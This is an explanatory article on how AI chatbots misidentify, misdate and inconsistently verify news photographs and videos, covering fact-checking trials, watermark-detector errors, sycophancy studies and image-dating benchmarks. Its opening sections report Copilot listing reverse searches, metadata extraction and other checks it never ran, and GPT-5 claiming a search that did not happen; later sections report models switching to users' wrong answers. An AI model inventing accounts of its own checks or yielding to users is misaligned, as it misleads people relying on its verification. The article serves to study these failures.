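The models often supported the verdict with the claim that no news organisation had published the picture. GPT-5 wrote that a "thorough reverse search" had not found a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza at reputable outlets or agencies, and it named Reuters among its examples. Reputable publications had printed the photograph, so GPT-5 either ran no such search or ran one that failed.

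The verdict could also change with the version of the picture. Some models labelled the downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the other way round. A screenshot can differ from the original in size, sharpness and cropping, and the model may react to any of these. But since a model picks its words partly at random, it might have given different verdicts on the same file. About four queries per photograph and model are too few to tell these explanations apart, because each version would need to be tested many times.

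Copilot went furthest in describing checks that it had not run. When shown a screenshot of a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar, it claimed to have extracted the camera metadata, which the screenshot did not contain. It also claimed to have searched Google Lens, TinEye and the Russian search engine Yandex, used a Bellingcat tool that analyses shadows, and consulted US Copyright Office records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

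Copilot produced its list without results from any of these tools. Fact-checkers' reports often end with a list of checks, and a model can imitate one as easily as it can imitate a photo caption. A user who saw six named methods agree on a date would trust the date more, and could not tell from the reply alone that all six results were invented.

### Full Fact's trial

The Tow Center researchers asked about genuine photographs with no false story attached. Full Fact's 2026 trial used claims from misleading posts already in circulation, which is closer to the situation in which people usually turn to a chatbot. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about each claim they were checking. They put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and several Gemini models just before publishing the fact check, and again after publication.

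Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after it. One entry can cover several models. Of the 33, 27 concern pictures or video. In about half of these, a chatbot accepted a fake or edited image as real, such as an AI-generated view of Earth from the Artemis II mission. In ten, one or more chatbots assigned real footage to the wrong event, as with the Glasgow fire. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so no error rate can be calculated.

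The choice of claims also affects which errors the trial could find. Full Fact mostly checks false or misleading claims, many of them in posts that present old footage as new, so a model that repeats a post's claim will be wrong nearly every time. With the Tow Center's photographs, a model that repeated a published caption would have been right.

### One march, misdated in both directions

Two of Full Fact's cases involve the Unite the Kingdom march in London on 13 September 2025. A second march with that name took place on 16 May 2026, and people posted footage of the first as though it were new. Before Full Fact published its findings, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro all misidentified a video of the 2025 march as footage of the May 2026 march.

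Full Fact debunked at least two such videos and did not say which one it used in the trial. One shows a large crowd crossing Westminster Bridge, with captions such as "London today". Full Fact's *Video of 2025 Unite the Kingdom protest shared as last weekend’s march* (2026) dates it to 2025 because that year's march crossed the bridge, while the 2026 march stayed north of the Thames. The clip had also been online since September 2025. The other is an aerial shot with the Guardian's watermark, which Full Fact (2026) also traced to the 2025 march. Someone who didn't know the routes would find little in either clip to distinguish the two marches.

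An old training cutoff alone can't explain this mistake. A model whose training data ended before May 2026 has no memory of the second march, so if it had relied on memory, it should have named the 2025 march or an older one. The later date must have come from the context, probably from the post's caption or from web pages about the new march. The cutoff may still have contributed, because a model trained before September 2025 would remember neither march and would have had no basis for contradicting a caption that said "today".

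Grok had made the opposite error about the first march. On the day of that march, London's Metropolitan Police posted a video of officers holding back a crowd on Whitehall. When a user asked when and where it was filmed, Grok answered that it appeared to show an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on 26 September 2020. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) identified a statue in the video that stands at the corner of Whitehall and Horse Guards Avenue, about five minutes' walk from Trafalgar Square. The police confirmed that they had filmed the video there shortly before 3pm. Grok gave the right date in many other replies.

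That error, five years too early, is consistent with Grok having matched the scene to older and better-known footage of London crowds and police. Trusting the police caption would have given the right date here but the wrong one in May 2026, so a chatbot can't avoid misdating footage by always trusting the caption over its memory, or the reverse. It needs evidence that shows which date is right, such as the route or an earlier copy of the clip.

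### After the fact checks appeared

Many answers improved after Full Fact published its articles online. All the models that had been wrong about a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window later answered correctly, as did those that had mistaken a Bengali-language campaign video for an election celebration. Grok cited Full Fact in its corrected answer about an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model cited it in its corrected answer about a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

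Other errors persisted. Gemini 3.1 Pro still dated the 2025 march to May 2026 and called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted the Artemis picture. In one text question about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, Grok corrected its original error but then denied that he was the mayor.

The improvements are good evidence that the chatbots can use a correct answer someone else has published, but weaker evidence that they can verify a picture themselves. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a similar pattern for fact-checking in general. Leading models did poorly even with web search and advanced reasoning, and did better when the researchers gave them carefully selected evidence. For a new picture, that evidence often doesn't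 exist yet when people start asking about it.

### The objections of OpenAI and Google

Both companies objected that Full Fact used a developer channel. This is a fair objection, because a consumer chatbot may have a different system prompt, search tools and model, so the results may not generalise to it. Full Fact says outsiders cannot tell which version the apps are using, so it chose several Gemini models to cover the possibilities. It did not specify a particular model for ChatGPT or Grok.

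Google's complaint about outdated models is partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models Full Fact tried, appears in seven of the 33 errors from before publication, compared with ten for 2.5 Pro, 11 for 2.5 Flash, 23 for Grok and nine for ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because Full Fact doesn't show that every model received every question. But seven errors is a lot for a model from what Full Fact called Google's most recent generation, and 3.1 Pro was the only model still listed as wrong about the march after the fact check.

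OpenAI's objection that the prompts contained links, not files, is the most serious. A model that can't open a link can use only the wording of the question and any search results. Some of the answers suggest that this happened. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. These would be strange mistakes for a model that had processed the picture, which shows a crowd with political banners.

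In other cases the models do seem to have received some information about the footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that a video of a Corpus Christi procession in Poland showed a protest in Southampton. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the country correctly but called the event a farmers' protest. It could have learned the country from the video, a comment under the post or another web page. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence of what a chatbot may tell someone who pastes in a link, but it can't show how well the same models date a video they can see. The Tow Center gave the models it tested the pictures directly, so OpenAI's objection does not apply to its results.

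### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Tow Center's August 2025 test on the models of late 2026, and its results may well underestimate them. GPT-5's lead over its predecessor suggests that chatbots would improve by running a proper reverse image search every time. They could then find most published news photographs and would avoid mistakes such as the one with the Moroccan kitchen. Searching would help much less with unpublished pictures.

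Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark, first reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The reported questions concern facts such as voter identification and migration figures, not pictures. The chatbots were usually right, but several of their errors were about time. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Both wrong answers had once been right, so old training data or an old web page could have produced them.

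## Putting the same image to the same chatbot more than once

Random word choice alone can lead a model to give different dates for the same picture. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model shown an undated street photograph answers 2023 with a probability of 45 per cent, 2024 with 35 per cent and 2025 with 20 per cent. Two people who upload the photograph separately get the same year with probability 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365, so they get different years about 64 per cent of the time. Three people all get the same year only about 14 per cent of the time.

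How often the answers differ depends on how widely the model spreads its probability across the possible years. If it gave a probability of 95 per cent to 2023, 4 per cent to 2024 and 1 per cent to 2025, two answers would differ only about 10 per cent of the time.

A developer can remove this disagreement by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the likeliest answer every time. Everyone who asks about the street photograph would then get 2023. If the photograph is from 2025, they would all get the wrong year, whereas with varied answers one in five would have got the right one.

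Answers from commercial services can vary a little even at temperature zero. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports 31 runs of GPT-4o on the same 625 images at this setting. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by a fraction of a percentage point, while three open models gave identical results every time. One possible reason is that a busy server processes many users' requests together, which slightly changes the rounding in its calculations and can affect the model's choice when two options are almost equally likely.

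Asking again in the same chat is a different test from asking in a new one, because the first answer is now part of the context. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the effect on text questions about whether an action was morally wrong. On questions where a model's answers varied, they inserted a verdict without reasons as the model's earlier answer, then asked again in a new user message. The model's new answer differed from the inserted verdict about half as often as an independent answer would have, and even less often when the inserted answer included reasons. A chatbot that repeats "2023" in one chat may be following its earlier answer, so measuring how much its answers vary requires asking in new chats.

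In June 2025, X users accidentally ran something like a large repeat test. An account posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, said it showed Tel Aviv, and challenged doubters to ask Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 replies, which DFRLab compared. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, and some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Of the replies posted before X attached a community note (a correction written by users), 34 per cent treated the damage as real, whether in Tel Aviv or elsewhere. If the rest rejected it, two of these replies picked at random would have disagreed about 45 per cent of the time.

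Sampling may not explain all of that disagreement, because people worded their questions differently and Grok could find new posts as the day went on. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times when calling the video inauthentic, but other replies still treated the video as real.

### Three answers about a White House image

On 22 January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later the White House posted a version in which she was crying. Reporters at The Intercept asked Gemini whether the White House version carried Google's SynthID watermark (*Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide*, 2026).

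Reporters at The Intercept first gave Gemini the White House image, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini answered that Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two, according to SynthID, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on this answer. A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result, so the reporters asked Gemini again. This time it called the White House image "an authentic photograph" and did not mention SynthID. In a third test, less than an hour later, it answered that a SynthID analysis showed the image was not made with Google AI, but that another company's AI might have been involved.

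Gemini probably gave its second answer by judging the picture by sight, without calling the detector. It also described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which fits Noem's photograph and not the one the reporters were asking about. If they asked in the same chat as before, Noem's photograph was still in the context and Gemini may have described that one. The Intercept doesn't say whether they started a new chat.

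The first and third answers contradict each other about the watermark, and the test cannot show which was right. The detector may have found a watermark that wasn't there the first time, or missed a real one the third time. Gemini may also have written the first answer without a result from the detector, much as Copilot invented its list of checks in the Tow Center test. Nobody disputes that the White House image was doctored, but the third answer was still correct if the person who altered it used another company's AI, or none at all.

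Google asked the reporters several times for the wording of their first prompt, but they had not kept it. They gave Google the files and described the prompt as a simple request to check for SynthID. The first test included three files, while Google now instructs users to check one at a time. Google's records might show what the detector returned in January, but the company never explained the discrepancy to The Intercept.

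### Reversing the order of the files

In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories traced a contradiction of this kind to a specific fault. *Warning*, by the site's co-founder Maarten Schenk, describes how Gemini found a watermark in a video and then, in later chats, found none in the same file. To investigate, Schenk prepared four files whose origin he knew: a picture of a robot generated with Gemini, a phone photograph of himself, and a short video of each.

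In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded two files, one real and one generated, and asked Gemini whether each file had a SynthID watermark. He uploaded the real file first in two of the chats and the generated file first in the other two. In all four, Gemini gave the second file the same result as the first.

The experiment is informative because Schenk reversed the order of the files. When he uploaded the robot first and his own photograph second, Gemini reported a watermark in both, which alone would have looked like a false positive on the photograph. When he uploaded the photograph first, Gemini correctly found no watermark in it, then wrongly found none in the robot. The files and the question were the same in both orders, so the wrong result depended on a file's position in the chat. If Gemini had been guessing about the second file, it would have had a one in sixteen chance of matching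 the first result in all four chats. Luck became a much less likely explanation when several of Schenk's colleagues reproduced the pattern with other files. The pattern also occurred with a photograph followed by a video.

The experiment did not show where the mix-up happened. Gemini's software may have sent the first file to the detector twice, or fetched a stored result. The model may also have repeated its earlier answer even though the detector returned the right result for the second file. A graphic after every question showed that Gemini was contacting a detection tool, but not which file the tool received. Schenk speculated that the fault came from building the detector into a chatbot, since OpenAI's checker is a separate website. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this. Google's message, as Schenk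 quotes it, doesn't give the cause.

The same fault is unlikely to explain The Intercept's results, because it would have made Gemini repeat an earlier result. Instead, Gemini gave different results for files in the same chat in the first test, and contradicted its first result in the later tests.

### Changing the language or the wording

During the war with Iran in March 2026, an AI-generated video circulated on X showing a barrage of missiles hitting without a sound. Grok misidentified the video in both English and Arabic, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026). Answering a question in English, it called the video real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a specific date. In Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza.

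Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19, a digital rights group, that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. This is plausible, and an Arabic question could also lead Grok to search Arabic posts that make different claims. But Grok had given contradictory answers about the airport video within a minute, so two replies in two languages are weak evidence that language made the difference. Testing this would require asking several times in each language and checking whether the answers differ more between languages than within one. *Traveling Across Languages* (2025) compared models' answers about landmark photographs in 15 languages and found high consistency within language families, such as the Romance languages, and weaker results in languages with less training material.

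Controlled studies show that wording alone can change an answer about an image. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) had a language model paraphrase 26,850 questions about chest X-rays. A second model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, which left 92,856 paraphrases. One paraphrase of "Is there a pneumothorax?" asked whether the X-ray showed a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. Across the nine models tested, 3 to 37 per cent of the paraphrases changed the yes-or-no answer, depending on the model and the set of X-rays. The models ran at temperature zero or similar settings, so random sampling should explain little of the difference.

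Replacing a word with a synonym changed 6 to 8 per cent of the answers. Rewording "Is there X?" as "Is there any sign of X?", or making a similar change, changed 25 to 35 per cent. People who ask about news pictures often vary their wording far more than this. For example, "When was this taken?" and "Is this from 2014?" aren't paraphrases, because the second suggests an answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also found that a model can give consistent answers because it makes little use of the picture. In one set, rewording the questions changed 9 per cent of answers from the larger of two Google medical models and 18 per cent from the smaller. When the researchers replaced each X-ray with a plain grey image, the larger model still gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the smaller. Similarly, a chatbot that dated every faded colour snapshot to 1974 would pass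 any test of consistency.

Accuracy scores can hide this instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models on microscope images of tissue and found no measurable change in accuracy when the questions were reworded, even though 8 to 23 per cent of the answers changed. This can happen when a model corrects some mistakes but makes about as many new ones.

Small changes to the file can have a similar effect. A model divides a picture into patches, so moving the picture by a few pixels puts different parts of the scene in each patch. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that slightly shifting an image, or cropping or padding it, changed a small model's answer at least once for 16 to 17 per cent of images. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that larger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also often failed after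 shifts of a few pixels. A chatbot may therefore give different verdicts on a photograph and its screenshot because of changes a person couldn't see.

Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports that the AI summaries in Google's image search gave different descriptions of two frames from a clip of the video game Arma 3, taken moments apart. One was described as an air-defence system and the other as a SpaceX rocket launch. But the summaries also changed when Full Fact repeated an identical search, so the choice of frame may not have caused the difference.

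### Disagreeing with the answer

Many people respond to a surprising date by disputing it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) tested how five models reacted when a user asserted a wrong answer about an image. The questions covered clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures, and photographs chosen to test for stereotypes. The researchers kept only the questions that a model had first answered correctly. They then either asked the question again with the user's false claim included, or made the claim in the same conversation after the model had answered. The table gives the share of answers that changed to the user's wrong one, averaged over five ways of making the claim.

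| Model | Claim in the question | Claim after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 37% | 11% |

Grok resisted the user's wrong answer much better once it had given its own. If the Grok that runs on X behaves the same way, a question such as "is this picture from 2014" could influence it more than a later objection would. Simply stating the wrong answer changed more answers on average than appealing to authority did. But the percentages count every switch to the user's answer, including any that would have happened if the researchers had just asked again. This matters most for the pathology questions, where the wrong answer was the opposite of the right one, so any change counted as accepting the user's answer.

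Huang and Zhang separated the effect of disagreement from ordinary variation. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, then subtracted the rate at which answers changed without it from the rate with it. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven models, using only text questions. They also asked each moral question 21 times beforehand to see how settled the model's answer was. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model's answers were clearly split than on questions where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect averaged 25.5 points overall but 91.7 points on the ten questions where its answers were most divided.

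If dates work the same way, a user's disagreement has the most effect on questions like when the street photograph was taken. A user who says "I think it's 2025" may well get the model to agree, but only because it had no strong evidence for 2023 either. The agreement is therefore almost no evidence of the photograph's actual date.

The wording of the objection also matters, and its effect varies by model. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively. Neither wording had much effect on Claude Opus 5. So a chatbot that keeps its date after "are you sure?" might still change it after "no, it's from 2015".

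### Finding out why an answer changed

To find the cause of a changed answer, a tester first has to measure how much the answers vary when nothing else changes, and then change one thing at a time. Each test in the table below needs several repeats in new chats, unless the tester is varying the conversation itself.

| Possible cause | Repeat test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
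| Sampling | Use the same file and wording within a short period | The answers vary anyway |
| Tool not called | Ask for the tool by name and compare replies with and without a sign that it ran | The odd answers come from replies without the tool |
| Tool result mixed up | Upload two files of known origin in both orders | The result follows the position in the chat |
| File altered | Alternate between the original and a screenshot | The answer follows the version of the file |
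| Wording or language | Alternate between two wordings, or two languages, for the same file | The answer follows the wording or language |
| Disagreement from the user | Replay the chat with and without the objection | The answer changes more often with the objection |
| Changed model or search results | Repeat the whole test on a later day, with search on and off | The answers agree within each day but differ between days |

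In the last test, if the answer changes only when search is on, that suggests the search results are the cause. If it still changes with search off, the cause is more likely the model or its instructions, which might include a new date. When Full Fact asked Google about errors in its image search summaries, Google blamed search results that had paired a matching picture with a false claim. Testers can check for this by saving the pages a chatbot cites.

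An update to the detection tool can also change its verdict on the same image. In October 2026 Full Fact reported that Google's public SynthID Detector had classified five politicians' pictures as made or edited with Google AI, although the people who posted them denied using AI. Google released an update on 15 October, a few days after Full Fact contacted it, and the Detector then returned "Unsure" for all five. The original verdicts were probably false positives, but they don't show that The Intercept's first result was one too.

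A few repeats can be enough to show a difference between two versions of an image if the difference is large. Google limits Gemini users to about ten image checks in 24 hours, which allows five checks of an original file and five of its screenshot. Suppose Gemini finds a watermark in the original all five times and never in the screenshot. If the version made no difference, five positive and five negative results would split completely by version in only 2 of the 252 possible arrangements, or slightly less than 1 per cent of the time. Ten checks would usually miss a smaller effect, such as a detector that finds the watermark in 90 per cent of originals and 70 per cent of screenshots.

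## Benchmarks of image dating and the part played by memorised content

Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but a model can also give the same wrong year every time. Researchers measure how far off the answers are with benchmarks, which are large fixed sets of images with known dates. Some sets give the year the photograph was taken, and others give the year the building, car or painting in it was made.

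### Scoring a guess

Mean absolute error is the average number of years between the guess and the true year, whether the guess is too early or too late. Accuracy within k years is the share of guesses that are at most k years off. Suppose a model sees photographs from 1931, 1968 and 2004 and guesses 1929, 1975 and 2004. It is off by 2, 7 and 0 years, so its mean absolute error is 3 years, and two of its three guesses are within 5 years.

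A few wild guesses can dominate the mean error. If the model had answered 1904 for the last photograph, its mean error would have risen to about 36 years, while its accuracy within 5 years would have fallen only from two in three to one in three. Neither measure shows whether a model tends to guess too early or too late. Researchers check this by averaging the signed differences, which in the original example gives 1.7 years too late.

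A mean error is also hard to interpret without knowing the range of dates in the set. If the photographs were spread evenly from 1950 to 1999, answering 1975 for every one would give a mean error of only 12.5 years.

### Early results

*Blind Dates* (Barancová, Wevers and van Noord, 2023) tested OpenCLIP on press photographs from 1950 to 1999, nearly all of them black and white. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and sentences into vectors and scores how well they match. It can't write an answer, so the researchers compared each photograph with the sentence "a photograph from the year 1950", and so on for each later year, and took the best-matching year as the model's guess. The mean error was 15.8 years, which is worse than always guessing the middle year would do on an evenly spread set. The guesses tended to be too early.

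The researchers suspected that OpenCLIP treated the lack of colour as a sign of age. When they coloured the photographs with software, the error fell to 13.2 years and the guesses tended to be slightly too late instead. They then trained a simple classifier to read the year from OpenCLIP's image vectors, which reduced the error to 6.65 years on the original photographs. The vectors therefore held much more information about dates than matching them to sentences had revealed. Most of the photographs show ordinary local scenes, not famous ones, so memorised content probably helped little. Photographs with people in them were easier to date, perhaps because of clothes and hairstyles.

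Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?*, set models the easier task of sorting photographs from 1826 to 2021 into four periods. CLIP models chose the right period 76 to 79 per cent of the time and beat twelve human testers. But half of the photographs were taken after 2000, so always choosing the latest period would have scored about 50 per cent. Early generative models, which answer in words, reasoned poorly about the dates even though they used a CLIP encoder.

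### A line of time inside the model

*A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) studies how CLIP-type models represent years. Its benchmark, TIME10k, has 10,091 images of cars, mobile phones, ships, musical instruments, aircraft and weapons. Models have to guess the year the object first appeared. That year is only the earliest possible date for the photograph, since someone may have photographed a 1968 car in 2004.

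The researchers first had each of 37 models encode a phrase such as "Was built in the year 1968" for every year from 1700 to 2024, which gave 325 vectors per model. The simplest way to date a picture is to choose the year whose vector best matches the picture's vector.

They then looked at how the year vectors of two of the models were arranged. Each vector has hundreds of numbers, but a projection into three dimensions showed the years lying along a bent line, roughly in chronological order. They fitted a smooth curve through them. To date a picture, they projected its vector into the same space, found the nearest point on the curve and read off the closest year. About 13 dimensions were enough to hold most of the information about time.

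The fitted curve puts the years in almost perfect order, but this is weak evidence because the researchers fitted it through the years in order. In a better test, they reduced the vectors to one dimension using a method that had no information about the order. The resulting sequence still had a rank correlation with the true order of 0.96 for CLIP and 0.92 for a related model, EVA-CLIP (1 would be perfect). Some of this correlation may arise only because neighbouring years share most of their digits. With the better models, pictures also often land near the right year, which is more important than the order of the years.

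The best model had a mean error of 6.2 years, and the worst had a mean error of 145 years. The good scores come mostly from cars and phones, which make up 87 per cent of the images. One of the best models dated each to within about 2.6 years on average, compared with 33 years for musical instruments. A violin changes much less from decade to decade than a phone does. Reading the year from the curve was slightly more accurate than direct matching for CLIP and no better for EVA-CLIP, so it is mainly useful for showing how the models represent time.

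The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. One CLIP model's mean error was 8.8 years when "Was built in the year" preceded the number and 48 years when the prompt was the number alone.

### YearGuessr and the advantage of fame

A model can date a car by judging its shape or by recognising the exact car and recalling when it came out. In *Beyond Memorization*, Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate skill from recall by comparing how well models date famous and obscure buildings. Their benchmark, YearGuessr, has one picture each of 55,546 buildings in 157 countries, taken from Wikipedia and its image library, Wikimedia Commons. The model must guess the year each building was constructed, which ranges from 1001 to 2024. The researchers tested more than 30 models on a fifth of the set.

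They measured a building's fame by its Wikipedia page views between July 2023 and July 2024. The table shows the percentage of guesses within 5 years of the true date for each of five groups.

| Model | Under 100 views | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 27 | 32 | 40 | 58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19 | 21 | 24 | 28 | 49 |
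| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 24 | 27 | 29 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 26 |
| YearCLIP | 20 | 20 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| CLIP | 14 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 8 |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 34% higher accuracy" on famous buildings, is a difference in percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model's accuracy was 24.23 per cent on the least famous buildings and 58.41 per cent on the most famous, about 2.4 times as high. The gap was 14 to 17 points for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2.

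All the generative models did better on the most famous group than on the least famous, although the difference was under one point for one small model, InternVL2-2B. The eight other models in the main comparison did better on the least famous group. Four of these were image-only networks that the researchers trained on other buildings from YearGuessr. The other four were CLIP-type models, including YearCLIP, which the researchers built.

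Judging by the published percentages, the most famous group has only about 113 buildings, compared with about 710 in the least famous group. Chance could therefore move Gemini's 34-point gap by about ten points either way, but it is very unlikely to have produced the whole gap. The reverse pattern, in which models do worse on famous buildings, is less certain. One image-only network, ConvNeXt-B, did 3.9 points worse on the most famous group, a difference of about four buildings. Eight models agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they were all tested on the same buildings.

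Over the whole test set, Gemini 2.0 Flash was off by 34 years on average, and 30 per cent of its guesses were within 5 years. Errors were much larger for old buildings. Gemini 1.5 Pro was off by 387 years for buildings from 1000 to 1150 and by 17 years for those from 1900 to 1950.

This complicates the comparison of regions. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a mean error of 24 years in the Americas, 58 in Europe and 63 in Africa. Szu-Tu and colleagues attribute such gaps to uneven training data, but Europe is well represented online, and its buildings are probably older on average than those in the Americas. Gemini also dated a similar share of buildings to within 5 years in Africa (25 per cent) and Europe (26 per cent).

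### Is it memory?

Szu-Tu and colleagues conclude that the generative models probably use memorised associations rather than reasoning about architecture. The image-only networks did slightly worse on famous buildings than on ordinary ones, which is evidence against the main rival explanation, that famous buildings are easier to date because they look distinctive or have better photographs. Those networks had learned mostly from ordinary buildings, which could explain why they did worse on unusual ones, but CLIP had no such training and also did worse on the famous group.

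The three Gemma 3 models are better evidence, although the paper gives them little emphasis. Going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) raised accuracy on the most famous buildings by 16 percentage points, but on the most obscure by only 4 (from 21 to 24 per cent, as rounded). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models show the same pattern. A larger model can store more facts, and the facts it stores are likely to concern buildings that many people write about. If larger models were mainly better at reading architecture, accuracy should have risen about as much on obscure buildings as on famous ones.

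Correct answers within the 5-year tolerance are also consistent with recall. A Gothic Revival façade may suggest the late nineteenth century, but a model usually has to know which building it is to date it to within 5 years.

Another possibility is that the generative models read a name or a date carved on the building. Image-only networks are poor at reading text, so comparing the two kinds of model doesn't rule this out. Blurring any text in the pictures would test it.

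Even if the advantage comes from memory, the benchmark doesn't show what the models memorised. They may have recognised the building and recalled its date, or they may have matched the exact photograph, since pictures on Wikipedia are very likely to be in their training data. Testing the models on unpublished photographs of the same buildings would distinguish these explanations, because only a model that knows the building could recall its date from a new photograph.

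Dating a photograph can also combine a recalled fact with visual evidence. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) describes a method that identifies a person, estimates their age from the face, and adds that age to their known birth year. A woman born in 1936 who looks 38 was probably photographed around 1974. The method needs no memory of the photograph itself, but identifying the wrong person gives the wrong date, as happened when chatbots mistook Pope Leo for Francis.

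Reliance on memory is a problem because a model's success with landmarks is weak evidence of how well it will date an ordinary house. Szu-Tu and colleagues treat the reliance itself as a flaw in the models' reasoning, but for someone who wants to know when a cathedral was built, a recalled date is better than an estimate based on the windows.

A correct answer in YearGuessr is even weaker evidence that a model can date the photograph itself. A model that recognises the Eiffel Tower can correctly give 1889 for the tower without being able to tell whether the photograph is from 1925 or last week. The answer would count as fully correct either way.

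### Colour as a false clue

In *Seeing Time*, Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) asked models what year each photograph was taken. They collected 1,028 photographs from 1952 to 2025 from Wikimedia Commons and removed any that showed the year in writing or had too few clues to date. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact year 56 per cent of the time and was off by 1.9 years on average. GPT-5.2 was exact 41 per cent of the time and off by 3.6 years on average. Always answering 2012 would have given a mean error of 9.9 years, lower than the 12.4 years of one small model, InternVL3.5-8B.

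These errors are much smaller than OpenCLIP's in 2023, but the photographs are easier to date. Nearly four in five date from 2002 or later, and many show World Cups, summits, well-known disasters or new phones. A model that recognises the event can recall its year, so a famous subject probably makes a photograph easier to date, as it does with buildings.

To test the effect of colour, Zhou and colleagues made 1,200 pairs of photographs, each pair from the same category, such as sports or electronics. They asked which photograph was older, first with both in colour, then with only the older one turned grey, and then with only the newer one turned grey. Nothing else in the pictures changed. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

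| Model | Both in colour | Older one grey | Newer one grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 86% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78% | 88% | 56% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65% | 91% | 25% |

When the newer photograph was grey, InternVL3.5-8B chose it as the older one three times out of four. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower than on the colour pairs, and Gemini's was less than 8 points lower. Treating grey photographs as older is therefore a common shortcut, but a strong model can largely avoid it.

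"Grey means old" is a sensible rule of thumb because most black-and-white photographs are old, but it fails when someone applies a filter to a new picture. The researchers also told five open models to consider whether they would give the same answer if the colours were swapped. This reduced the average gap between the two grey conditions from 49 to 28 points. The gap was still 38 points for sports pictures but only 8 for electronics, where the shape of a device is a better clue to its age.

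The experiment covers only the complete removal of colour. The AI-generated picnic snapshot instead has an orange cast and a printed border, which might mislead a model in the same way, but nobody can infer the size of that effect from the greyscale images.

Zhou and colleagues also asked one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to rate its confidence in each year it guessed, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were useful for ranking its guesses. It had the exact year 58 per cent of the time when its confidence was 95 to 99, compared with 17 per cent when its confidence was 70 to 79. But the ratings in both ranges were far too high as probabilities of being exactly right, and the model went below 70 for only two of the 1,028 photographs.

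### Dating the style instead of the object

Fame and colour both depend on which pictures people keep, describe and put online. Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, argue that museum collections are a biased sample of what artists made, because curators chose which works to buy, catalogue and digitise. A model trained on the resulting images may seem to have learned art history when it has partly learned the history of collecting. They call this "temporal entanglement".

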